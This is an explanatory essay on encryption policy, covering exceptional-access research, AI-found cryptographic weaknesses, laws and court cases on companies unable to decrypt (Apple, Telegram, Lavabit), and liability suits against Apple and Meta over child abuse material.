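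Green himself, with Gabriel Kaptchuk and Gijs Van Laer, published the most careful attempt in 2021. They defined what it means for an access system to resist abuse, then looked for constructions that provably met the definition. In their scheme, each message carries a second encryption for the police, as in the simple scheme with Alice and Bob. But the mathematics ensures that the police can open it only if a judge has authorized them *and* a public ledger has recorded information about the authorization.

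The three cryptographers distinguished two kinds of access. Prospective access lets police read only messages sent after a warrant takes effect, and the cryptographers showed how to build it from fairly standard tools. Retrospective access also covers messages sent before the warrant. To build that, they needed extractable witness encryption, which locks a message so that only someone with a solution to a given puzzle can open it. Here the solution is the judge's authorization together with proof that it was published. They also showed that any system meeting their definition of retrospective access would provide a form of extractable witness encryption, which nobody knows a practical way to build.

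This is the closest thing to an impossibility result in the debate, but it applies only to retrospective access with these safeguards. A practical version of the tool would remove the obstacle, and a government could also accept weaker safeguards.

The main objection is that a corrupt judge and a corrupt police officer could still use the system together. Green and his colleagues promise only "abuse resistant" access, as the system's name indicates. The ledger would leave public evidence of the pair's actions, which might deter them or help someone catch them. That is more than many wiretap systems offer, but it depends on someone reading the ledger and being free to act on it. The three cryptographers warned that their system was not ready for use, and Savage said much the same of his.

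Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to the research itself, partly because officials could use it to suggest that experts were divided. Her worry had some basis, since the US attorney general cited Ozzie's proposal in a 2019 speech. The researchers reply that more research helps people defend encryption against bad proposals.

### What the security argument leaves out

Joan Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Yale, wrote in 2019 that nobody had shown that every useful form of access would create unacceptable risk. She agreed that no existing proposal was fit to use, but thought it unrealistic for her colleagues to treat the question as closed. She was right that nobody had shown this, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove it, because "useful" and "unacceptable" are value judgements. Mathematicians could prove that every design within some model has a certain weakness,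 but legislators would still have to decide how much the weakness mattered.

Monteiro also argues that the security case, even if correct, cannot fully justify the objection to exceptional access. If privacy is only a matter of security, a government can offset a loss of security in one place with a gain in another. Suppose a legislature required Savage's system but allowed police to search phones only for crimes that carry more than five years in prison. Fewer searches might make up for the added risk, and someone who cared only about total security would then have no reason to object.

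In 2014 Bellovin, Blaze and two colleagues argued that police should exploit flaws that phones already have, under strict rules, instead of demanding new ones. Many critics of backdoors accept this. But hacking tools are dangerous too. In 2017 someone took 900 gigabytes of data from Cellebrite, which sells such tools to police. Police spending also gives companies like Cellebrite a reason to keep flaws secret. Monteiro's best example is an imaginary law that requires escrow on every phone and forbids police to buy hacking tools. If the law made phones safer overall, anyone who equated privacy with security would have to call it a victory for privacy, even though the state would gain a way into every phone.

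A critic could answer that such a law would make phones less safe. Monteiro accepts that it might, and that nobody has a good way to measure the effect. He asks whether critics would drop their objection if measurements showed that the law did not make phones less safe. He thinks most would not, and I suspect he is right, though he does not offer an alternative account of what privacy protects.

Some of the same critics came close to admitting this in 2021, in a fourteen-author report, "Bugs in Our Pockets". "Bugs in Our Pockets" responded to Apple's plan to check photos on users' own devices for images of child abuse before the photos reached its cloud storage. This method, called client-side scanning, examines content outside the encryption and leaves the encryption mathematically intact, so no theorem about ciphers is relevant.

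The fourteen did make security arguments. A scanner on every phone adds complexity and gives attackers something new to exploit, and people could trick the matching software into missing targeted images or flagging innocent ones. A government could also press a company to look for other kinds of content. But Monteiro points out that they never claimed Apple's system was less secure than scanning the same photos on a company's servers, as other firms already did. Their deepest objection was to searching everyone's private data all the time, without a warrant or any suspicion, which they wrote "crosses a red line." That objection is about what governments may do to people, so it would apply even to a scanner that never made a mistake.

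### How far to trust the ciphers

All of these arguments depend on the ciphers working. In the second half of 2026, AI systems gave people several reasons to check whether they do. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected products in use.

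On 30 November Anthropic published results about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Several new encryption standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, rely on certain lattice problems being hard to solve. To keep keys short, the standards use lattices with a repeating algebraic structure, and an AI model had found a quantum attack that exploits this structure.

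CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, explains why the attack matters in theory but not yet in practice. For lattices with a fixed number of components, each of size n, the running time grows roughly like n^(log n) instead of exponentially. If we ignore constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises n^(log₂ n) only from 2^64 to 2^81, while 2^n goes from 2^256 to 2^512. But the constants are so large that the panel estimated the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards, a scale it called "galactic" and much worse than older attacks. The panel expected improvements soon but advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far less effort.

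A footnote in the panel's statement may be more unsettling. It mentions that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed assumption about how long any method must take to solve certain logic problems, and that this has led to slightly faster ways to attack structured lattices with ordinary computers. Researchers had trusted the hypothesis for much the same reason they trust RSA.

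The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December are a separate matter. The two companies say that the new standards rest on different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses. Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026) that American agencies had already warned on 2 December of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but had said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to the new standards. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), Schneier was surprised by the advice because the replacements are relatively new.

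Nobody has officially named the affected systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected some early guesses, including one by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda. He inferred from the wording of the official advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many messaging apps use to agree on keys, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". On 6 December, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reported that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the findings weakened the underlying assumptions or broke them completely. A day later, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the NSA had already made the companies stop their AI research on cryptography and had proposed rules for future work.

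Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argued against slowing such research. She won a Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. In her view, confidence should rest "not on the absence of attacks" but on how well systems stand up to scrutiny and change in response to it, which would make any description of a system as "unbreakable" provisional.

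These findings do not give the police the access they wanted, because anyone who discovers a mathematical weakness can use it, with or without a warrant. The findings also make exceptional access harder to maintain. In the scheme with Alice and Bob, an eavesdropper can attack either copy of the key, so the message is only as safe as the weaker copy. If Bob's phone moved to a new standard while the authority kept its old public key, the eavesdropper would attack the authority's copy. CIRG recommends building systems whose parts engineers can replace quickly, but a component that the law required on every phone and that thousands of police forces relied on would probably be among the last to change.

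## How did encryption laws treat companies that said they could not comply?

A company that resists an order can claim that it is unable to do what the order demands, without having to prove that nobody can build secure access. In 1994 the US Congress accepted that excuse in advance for phone companies. Britain later gave its ministers the power to stop companies from becoming unable to comply, and other governments have tried approaches in between.

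### A carrier without the key

Section 103(b)(3) of the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA), a 1994 wiretap law, does not require a carrier to decrypt a customer's call unless the carrier supplied the encryption and "possesses the information necessary to decrypt" it. If the customer bought a scrambler from another firm, the carrier has to give the police only the scrambled call. The same is true if the carrier sold the scrambler but only the customer has the keys.

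Under this rule, a court needs to find out only who supplied the encryption and who has the key, so nobody has to judge what is feasible. The carrier decides who has the key when it designs the service, because the Act does not authorize law enforcement agencies to "require any specific design" or to prohibit a feature. The House committee that considered the bill confirmed that a carrier could offer encryption that it could not undo.

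Congress addressed other practical difficulties by allowing the government to pay for compliance. A carrier can ask the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, to decide whether meeting the interception requirements is "reasonably achievable" on its newer equipment. If the commission decides it is not, the government can pay the extra cost. If the government declines, the law treats the carrier as having complied.

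CALEA does not cover "information services", which include most email and messaging. For these services, the police relied on the general powers of the courts, and a provider that held a key had little protection. Lavabit, a small American email company, used a single private key to secure its connections with about 400,000 users. In 2013, as Monteiro recounts, the FBI obtained an order for this key to target Edward Snowden, who had leaked NSA documents. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, first handed over the key as eleven pages of print too small to read. After a judge imposed fines of $5,000 a day, he supplied a usable copy and closed the service. Levison had serious objections to the order, but he could not claim that he was unable to comply, because he had the key.

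### Apple and the FBI

Apple put itself in a stronger position in September 2014, when it released the iPhone software iOS 8 and told customers that it could no longer bypass their passcodes. It said it was therefore "not technically feasible for us to respond to government warrants" for data on locked phones. Apple had often complied with such warrants before.

The claim depended on how the phone made its keys. The phone combined the owner's passcode with a secret number built into its processor and used the result to protect most of the data. Apple kept no record of the number, and it never left the processor, so nobody could copy the data to a faster computer and guess passcodes there. Every guess had to go through the phone, which imposed growing delays and could erase its contents after ten failures.

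All this was true of the software Apple had shipped. It did not cover software that Apple could still write.

In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered one attacker's work iPhone. His employer, the county, owned the phone and agreed to a search. On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to give "reasonable technical assistance" by making a version of iOS, for that phone only, that would remove the automatic erasure and the delays after wrong guesses and let the FBI enter passcodes electronically. The FBI needed Apple because the phone would run new system software only if Apple had signed it.

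The order did not require anyone to break a cipher. By Apple's published figures, each guess took about 80 milliseconds, so trying all 10,000 four-digit passcodes would take about 13 minutes, and trying a million six-digit codes would take 22 hours. Guessing a passcode of six random lower-case letters and digits could have taken five and a half years, even with Apple's help.

Apple did not claim that it was unable to write the software, and one of its managers estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, wrote in an open letter that the government wanted something Apple did not have and "something we consider too dangerous to create". He feared that the software would be used on more than one phone, and he had some reason to, since the Manhattan district attorney said that he had 175 locked iPhones. In court, according to Monteiro,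 Apple argued mainly that the All Writs Act, an eighteenth-century law that lets judges issue orders in support of their other powers, did not authorize the order. It also argued that the burden violated its right to due process and that forcing it to write code violated its freedom of speech.

American judges had applied the All Writs Act to outside companies since a 1977 Supreme Court case about a telephone company, provided that the burden was not unreasonable. A judge would therefore have decided how much work Apple had to do. In a parallel case in Brooklyn, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein refused the government's request even though Apple admitted that it could still extract some data from the phone, which ran iOS 7. He thought it was for Congress to create the power to compel that help.

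In the San Bernardino case, the government told the court that it could not get into the phone without Apple's help. This proved wrong in March 2016, when the FBI got in with an outside party's help and the case ended without a ruling. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had not consulted all of its own technical staff before going to court, and that the head of one unit knew of a contractor who had nearly finished developing a way in.

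Apple's claim, by contrast, somewhat improved the public debate. Officials had spent more than a year asking for access in general terms. Because Apple could not simply unlock the phone, the FBI had to describe the software it wanted and accept limits on its use. People could then argue about whether Apple should write that software.

### Australia's "systemic weakness"

Australia's parliament tried to write limits of this kind into law. It passed the Assistance and Access Act on 6 December 2018, nearly seventeen months after Turnbull's remark about the laws of mathematics. The act lets the attorney-general use a "technical capability notice" to order a company to build a new means of helping the authorities. But a notice may not require a company to build a "systemic weakness", including any new capability to decrypt, into its encryption or other protection, and it may not stop a company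 from repairing such a weakness.

The Act defines a systemic weakness as one that "affects a whole class of technology". A weakness that a company introduces only into devices connected with a particular person falls outside the definition unless it is likely to jeopardize the security of other people's information. It meets that condition only if it creates a material risk that an outsider could access otherwise secure information.

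The Australian definition rules out something like the Clipper chip but does not settle a case like San Bernardino. The FBI could have argued that its software would affect one phone, and Apple could have argued that the existence of signed software for defeating the passcode limits put every iPhone at material risk. They were already having that dispute, and the definition would have changed only the terms they used.

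In Australia, a company must comply with a technical capability notice only "to the extent that" it is capable of doing so, and the attorney-general must be satisfied that compliance is practicable and technically feasible. A company that disputes the notice can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired senior judge. The attorney-general must consider their report but does not have to follow it. These rules have had little testing, because the authorities relied on voluntary requests and issued no such notices in the law's first years.

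### Britain's duty to remain able

The British power, also called a technical capability notice, works differently. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a minister can give a company a notice if the minister considers it necessary and proportionate and a Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance, approves it. The notice can include obligations relating to the removal of "electronic protection", including encryption, that the company itself applied. The Act contains no ban on systemic weaknesses.

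Section 255 of the Act requires the minister to consult the company and to "take into account" the technical feasibility and likely cost of complying. A minister who considers the company's objection and rejects it has met that requirement. The company "must comply" with the notice, but it can ask for a review, in which the minister must consult a technical board and a Judicial Commissioner. Under the Act as Parliament passed it, the minister can then confirm the notice only with the approval of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the oversight body.

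Parliament also used "practicable" in an unusual way. In most law, officials can demand only what is practicable. Here, ministers may create obligations to ensure that it "is (and remains) practicable" for companies to carry out warrants. A company that says its encryption prevents it from helping is therefore describing the problem that the notice is meant to solve.

Apple's dispute with the British government concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to most of what a customer stores in iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple can comply with a warrant for much of a customer's data only if the setting is off, because Apple then keeps the keys. Apple withdrew the setting in Britain in February 2025, soon after press reports that the government had given it a notice.

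Observers disagree about whether Apple refused the order or complied with it. Forno, in *Governments continue losing efforts to gain backdoor access to secure communications*, describes the order as a demand for a worldwide backdoor and the withdrawal as a refusal. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, says Apple "effectively complied". Martin is right if the notice concerned only people in Britain, because the withdrawal returned the keys to Apple and restored its ability to help the government. If the notice covered customers everywhere, as the press reported at the time, Apple had not done most of what it required.

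A company may not reveal even that a notice exists without the minister's permission, so outsiders cannot check what it demands. The secrecy also weakens the minister's duty to consider whether compliance is feasible. *Keys Under Doormats* had asked governments for a concrete technical proposal that experts could examine. Britain may have issued one, but independent engineers cannot see it.

The public information comes largely from a judgment of 19 November 2026 by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), three judges of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. They recount that in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. On 1 October the *Financial Times* reported that the government had made a new order in September, this time for British users' data only. Apple's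 first legal claim ended because of what the judges call a "change of circumstances", and Apple brought a second in July 2026. Privacy International, a campaign group, is pursuing a separate challenge with three others.

The government argued that confirming that a notice existed would damage national security. The judges disagreed and confirmed that the government had given Apple one. They did not decide whether the notice was lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. The anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that people outside Britain could still turn on Advanced Data Protection on 21 November.

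After the judgment, a government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability" to help investigators. By this account, Apple would not have to build anything. But Apple could not keep that ability over data for which only the customer had the keys, so it would have to stop offering those customers the encryption or add another way to access their data. The government has never had to defend that choice to the public in those terms.

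### Scanning "where technically feasible"

Section 121 of Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, require a service to use "accredited technology" to find child sexual abuse material, in private messages as well as public posts, if Ofcom considers this necessary and proportionate. WhatsApp and Signal said they would rather lose the British market than weaken their encryption.

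On 6 September 2023, as the bill neared the end of its passage, the minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue a notice only "where technically feasible" and only for technology that met minimum standards of accuracy. Opponents of the power welcomed this as a retreat, but the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, correctly replied that the bill had not changed. The power remained, and Parliament also allowed Ofcom to order a company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find suitable technology, so a company is not exempt just because no tool exists yet.

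The minister's phrase did not resolve the main disagreement. If "feasible" means only that engineers can build a scanning system, scanning encrypted services was already feasible, as Apple's 2021 plan for checking photos had shown. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. If "feasible" also means that scanning must not make phones less secure or open them to other kinds of search, most of Apple's critics would say that nobody has managed it. An accuracy standard cannot settle which meaning applies, because software can recognize images very accurately and still give attackers a way in.

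Ofcom has to choose a meaning when it decides whether to issue a notice. Before issuing one, it must get a report from an independent expert. Ministers approve the accuracy standards, and the company can appeal to a tribunal. This is a reasonable way to settle a technical question, but Parliament also left Ofcom to decide a political one, which is how much insecurity to accept in return for finding more abuse.

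### *Podchasov v. Russia*

Russian law did not excuse companies that were unable to comply. In 2017 the FSB, Russia's security service, ordered the messaging company Telegram to supply the information needed to decrypt the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism-related activity. Telegram replied that the users had used its end-to-end encrypted "secret chats", and that it could not comply without creating a backdoor that would weaken encryption for everyone. One Russian court fined the company, and another ordered internet providers to block the app.

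Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which found on 13 February 2024 that Russia had violated his right to respect for private life. The court held that requiring providers to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages risked forcing them to "weaken the encryption mechanism for all users", and that the requirement was disproportionate to its aim.

Telegram had offered its inability to comply as an excuse, which the judges turned into an argument about other people's rights. On their reasoning, it does not matter that a company could build what the police want with enough effort if doing so would expose millions of users who are under no suspicion. This argument is stronger than a plea of inability because a government cannot answer it by telling the company to try harder or by offering to pay.

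The judges' decision depends on the technical premise that nobody can give access to a few users' messages without weakening encryption for everyone. In 2018, two officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed a way around this, in which a messaging company would secretly add the police to a suspect's chat without changing the encryption. Forno reports that French legislators recently considered such a "ghost" participant but removed it from their bill after experts objected. The method would not reveal old messages, which the FSB also wanted. Every copy of the app would also need the ability to hide a participant from the others, so the judges' premise may well still hold. But a government that drafted a narrower order than Russia's could at least make the judges examine that premise.

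Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights by the time of the judgment. Britain and all EU member states still belong to it, so Apple and the campaigners can cite the case in 2027.

### The European Union

The European Commission's 2022 proposal for a regulation against child sexual abuse, which opponents call "Chat Control", would have let a court or independent authority order a messaging service to detect abuse material, even if the service was encrypted. The Commission left the choice of technology to the provider, which let it avoid explaining how detection would work. A provider of end-to-end encrypted messages would have had to scan them on users' devices or give up the encryption.

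Once critics had made this plain, governments had to decide whether they wanted client-side scanning. The technical argument clarified that choice but did not decide the outcome by itself. Germany's government, for instance, ruled out scanning people's chats without grounds for suspicion. On 26 November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, adopted a position that no longer obliged companies to scan. Ken Macon, quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025), argued that the law would instead pressure companies indirectly, by rewarding or penalizing services according to whether they scanned "voluntarily".

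The argument in 2026 has mostly been about that voluntary scanning. Companies need a law that permits it because EU privacy rules would otherwise block it. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported in July that governments had adopted a temporary law of this kind that exempts end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. Negotiators had also provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the permanent regulation, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

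EU governments and the Parliament remained divided over everything else. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) described the choice in June as one between letting services scan all their users and making them scan suspects. At least nine governments wanted to let companies search for known abuse images, new abuse images and attempts by adults to groom children. The Parliament wanted searches only for known images, aimed at particular users and approved in advance. By late November, there was talk of bypassing the Parliament's negotiating team, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026).

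Encryption became an issue again with a leaked proposal from Ireland, which was chairing the Council. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported that the proposal would delete the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. The change would remove a legal obstacle for companies willing to scan, but Signal would need no excuse to decline because scanning would be voluntary. The last round of talks was due on 8 December, and if it fails, the temporary law will remain in force until 3 April 2028.

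### Companies that make themselves unable

Apple cannot read certain backups and Telegram cannot read secret chats because each company chose to design them that way. Courts are usually suspicious of people who cause their own inability to obey. An American judge will not punish someone for failing to do what is truly impossible, but many courts refuse this defence to a person who caused the impossibility to escape the order. Similarly, the Commission's 2022 proposal excused a provider from an order to take down abuse material in cases of "de facto impossibility not attributable to it".

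Encryption does not fit this rule easily, because companies usually choose their design before they receive an order and have a good reason not to store keys, which attract thieves. Some companies may also like being unable to answer warrants. A court would struggle to separate the two motives, since the same design serves both.

Banks are a more useful comparison because the law requires them to know who their customers are. A bank could protect its customers' privacy very well by never learning their names, but it could not use that as an excuse when investigators asked it to identify them. Legislators imposed this requirement and accepted that criminals would sometimes steal the records. A messaging company that cannot comply has a good defence if lawmakers left the design to the company, as Congress did in CALEA. But if a valid law required the company to remain able to comply, it admits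 to breaking that law when it says it cannot.

Britain has gone furthest in restricting changes that would leave a company unable to comply. Since a 2024 amendment, a company that asks for a review of a government notice must not make changes during the review that would reduce its ability to help, and ministers can require some companies to tell them about planned changes in advance. These rules address the problem openly, but they also let officials delay security improvements, and a company may have no lawful way to tell its customers why an improvement is late.

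Ministers have less control over companies abroad. They can give a foreign company a notice, but under the Act they can enforce it in court only if it relates to certain powers, mainly interception and obtaining records about communications. A company can also leave the country or withdraw a feature, as Apple did with Advanced Data Protection. Apple said it could not switch the feature off for British customers who were already using it, so it would give them time to turn it off themselves if they wanted to keep their iCloud accounts.

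## Did encryption end companies' responsibility for harm on their services?

Besides the contents of messages, governments and victims may want a technology company to look for abuse on its service or pay when someone is harmed there. End-to-end encryption prevents the company from handing over content and makes abuse harder to detect, but the law determines whether the company is liable for harm.

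### What a company can still do

Suppose a man uses an encrypted app to ask a 13-year-old he has never met for nude photographs. The company has no key to decrypt his messages, so it cannot give the police their contents. It can usually tell the police which accounts exchanged messages, when, and from what internet addresses, unless it chose not to keep those records. Signal keeps so little that it has answered American subpoenas with not much more than the dates an account was created and last connected.

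Companies commonly detect abuse images with software such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which reduces a picture to a numerical fingerprint that barely changes when the picture is resized. They compare this fingerprint with those of images that child protection organizations have identified. A server that receives only encrypted files cannot do this, because an encrypted picture does not resemble the original. Client-side scanning still works, because it happens on the phone before the picture is encrypted.

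Some warning signs do not depend on the content of messages. The company may see that a man has written to forty children in a day and that none replied. Its software may have recommended a child's account to him. The company could stop recommending children's accounts to adults, or block messages from adults whom a child does not know.

The child can also report the conversation, and encryption does not prevent the company from checking that the report is genuine. In 2016, Facebook introduced a way to do this, now known as message franking, for Messenger's optional encrypted chats. The sender's phone computes a tag from the message and a random key. It encrypts the message and the key for the recipient but leaves the tag visible to Facebook. Facebook stamps the tag with the sender's identity and the time, without learning what the message says. If the recipient reports the message, her phone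 sends Facebook the message, the key and the stamped tag. Facebook recomputes the tag, and a match proves that the sender sent that message.

Reporting does not help when two adults exchange abuse images and neither wants to be caught. Their contacts may look ordinary, so without scanning, the company may never learn of the images.

### Apple's scanning plan

In August 2021, Apple announced that it would scan photos on customers' phones. The Next Web's *Apple wins dismissal of iCloud child abuse imagery lawsuit* describes how the system, NeuralHash, would have compared the photos with databases of known abuse images. Apple held the keys to every photo in iCloud at the time, so it could have scanned them on its own servers instead.

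The phone would have attached to each photo an encrypted record of its comparison. The owner could not have seen whether a photo matched, and Apple could have opened the records only after about thirty matches in one account. An employee would then have looked at low-resolution copies of the matching photos before reporting the account to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports.

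Apple delayed the plan within weeks, after heavy criticism, and dropped it in December 2022. At about the same time, it announced Advanced Data Protection, its optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud.

Apple cannot scan the stored photos of customers who turn the setting on. But it still holds the keys for everyone else, so encryption does not prevent it from checking their photos on its servers. Apple can still defend its decision not to check them on grounds of privacy.

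### The suits against Apple

Two women whose childhood abuse appears in images that still circulate sued Apple in California in 2024. They used the names Amy and Jessica and hoped to represent other victims. Their central claim, quoted in Goldman's *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*, was that Apple's failure to use any known detection method was a "design defect" because Apple could have used one safely. In January 2026, they called Apple's privacy concerns a pretext, according to Law360's *Amy et al v. Apple Inc*.

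West Virginia's attorney general, John McCuskey, sued Apple on a similar theory in February 2026. His complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *West Virginia Sues Apple Over Child Sex Abuse Material* (2026), accuses Apple of "specific design choices" that foreseeably enabled crime. JURIST's *West Virginia attorney general sues Apple over encryption, child pornography* (2026) reports that the complaint also quotes Apple's head of fraud, who in 2020 called iCloud "the greatest platform for distributing child porn". McCuskey's office says in *West Virginia lawsuit against Apple for allowing child sexual abuse materials* that not using the available technology "is a choice".

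According to the same press release, Apple made 267 reports to NCMEC in 2023, Google made 1.47 million and Meta made more than 30.6 million. The gap mainly shows which companies were looking for abuse images. Federal law requires companies to report the images they know about but doesn't require them to search, so a company that never searches has little to report. The counts don't measure how much abuse each service hosts, since Meta runs social networks and iCloud is mostly private storage.

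The Fourth Amendment is a reason to leave searches voluntary. It restricts searches by the government, but not searches that a company makes for its own purposes. If the law forced Apple to search, a defendant could argue that Apple had searched without a warrant as an agent of the police, and ask the court to exclude the evidence.

Apple's main defence in California was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, under which no online service shall be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a libel on a website, the victim can sue the user but generally not the website. American courts have read the section broadly, so it also protects decisions about what to remove. It does not protect a company from federal criminal charges or from claims about its own statements.

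On 13 July 2026, Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case for good. She reasoned that a tool for detecting abuse images has to review what users upload, so the duty that Amy and Jessica proposed would treat Apple as a publisher. She distinguished an earlier case against Twitter, in which the appeals court had allowed a claim about a faulty system for reporting abuse, because Twitter could have fixed that system without monitoring posts.

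Her distinction resembles the one encryption imposes. A company can improve its reporting tools without reading private messages, so neither Section 230 nor encryption prevents it from doing so. Both are obstacles to scanning, which requires access to content.

But the ruling had very little to do with encryption. Apple won because of a statute that Congress could amend, and it would have had the same defence if it had not encrypted any photos. Goldman, a law professor who supports the outcome, complains that the opinion mentions encryption only twice, although he thinks it was the main reason for Apple's decisions. The judge expressly left open whether those decisions had contributed to the women's injuries. She called victims the "collateral damage" of an ineffective legal system and said that if lawmakers wanted companies to look for abuse images, they had to require it.

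After the ruling, Amy and Jessica's lawyer said they were considering their options, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026). In West Virginia, Apple tried to move the case to federal court by arguing that its reports to NCMEC meant it was acting under a federal officer. A federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to state court, and Apple has filed a notice of appeal. No court has yet decided whether choosing not to detect abuse can make Apple liable when Section 230 does not apply.

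### What EARN IT would have changed

The EARN IT bill, which senators first introduced in 2020, would have removed Apple's best defence. Under the original version, companies could have kept their immunity from claims about child abuse material by following practices that a government commission drew up. Forno writes that provisions later dropped from the bill would have forced companies to scan messages and photos, which opponents saw as a stealthy way around end-to-end encryption.

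Later versions made the commission's practices voluntary. They would instead have removed Section 230's protection against civil claims and state criminal charges over child abuse material. Amy and Jessica could then have pursued their claims against Apple, but they would still have had to prove that it broke some other law and that this caused their injuries.

The senators also tried to reassure users of encryption. The 2022 and 2023 versions of their bill said that offering end-to-end encryption could not be an "independent basis" for liability, but they let courts consider it as evidence if it was otherwise admissible. A plaintiff could therefore have told a jury that a company knew about abuse on its service and then encrypted messages anyway. The bill never reached a full vote, but a jury in New Mexico has since heard a similar argument.

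### New Mexico and Nevada against Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. That month, Meta began encrypting Messenger chats end to end by default. *New Mexico's Meta Ruling and Encryption* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an essay that called the decision to encrypt Messenger one of the state's key pieces of evidence. KQ2 reported that the state also raised concerns that encrypting teenagers' Instagram chats could make it harder for police to catch predators. Midway through the trial, Meta said it would stop supporting encrypted chats on Instagram later in the year.

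The jury found against Meta on 24 March 2026. According to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the jurors had to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. They counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The penalties were for what Meta had told the public or left out, and one cannot tell from the total how much encryption influenced the jurors.

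Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole. On 6 August he ruled that it had. Much of the evidence he relied on about sexual exploitation concerned the accounts that Meta's software recommended to users. In an internal study from June 2019, 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. In a chat the next year, an employee wrote that Facebook's "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the adult–child connections that broke the company's rules. Meta could have changed both features without reading users' messages.

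The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, on top of the jury's penalty, to help repair the harm. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) lists changes he required for users in the state. Meta must stop recommending children's accounts to adults and prevent adults from messaging children they are not already connected to. It must limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month on its platforms and get better at identifying children.

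PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* reports that the judge left encryption alone on WhatsApp and Facebook. He found that WhatsApp did not contribute to the nuisance, because it does not recommend content or people. Age checks caused more difficulty because he held that federal children's privacy law prevented him from ordering Meta to request personal data from children. Meta has said it will appeal.

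Nevada challenged encryption more directly when it asked a court in February 2024 to stop Meta from encrypting minors' Messenger chats by default. Meta's witnesses replied that other services also encrypted messages by default, including Apple's iMessage, which they said 80 to 85% of young Americans use. But the Eighth Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (2026) also records that Meta does not use default encryption on Messenger Kids, its separate service for children. Meta can evidently decide product by product whether to encrypt young people's messages.

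Meta also invoked Section 230. In April 2026 the Nevada Supreme Court held that Section 230 did not prevent the state from winning on the facts it alleged, which included false statements and failures to warn. In July Judge Joanna Kishner granted the state's request in part. According to the Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Announces Win in Case Against Meta*, she barred Meta from making false statements or omissions about the safety of Messenger's encryption for Nevadans under 18. Meta can comply by being honest about what encryption does, including that it stops Meta from seeing what a stranger sends to a child.

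### Can liability amount to a ban?

Defenders of encryption worry that such cases could push companies to abandon it, which access laws have not done. Suppose a state allowed end-to-end encryption but made a company pay for every crime that scanning its users' messages would have revealed. A company with a billion users could not predict how much it would owe, and might well remove encryption for all of them to avoid the liability, even though no legislature had voted to ban it.

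Juries may also find it hard to see the benefits of encryption. A child whom a predator found through an app can testify, but nobody can identify the people whose messages thieves would have stolen without encryption, so the case for it rests largely on experts and statistics. And a company with a good defence may have to go through a trial to use it. EPIC, a privacy group, explains that in August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states refused to let Meta appeal a ruling that partly rejected its Section 230 defence before the case ended.

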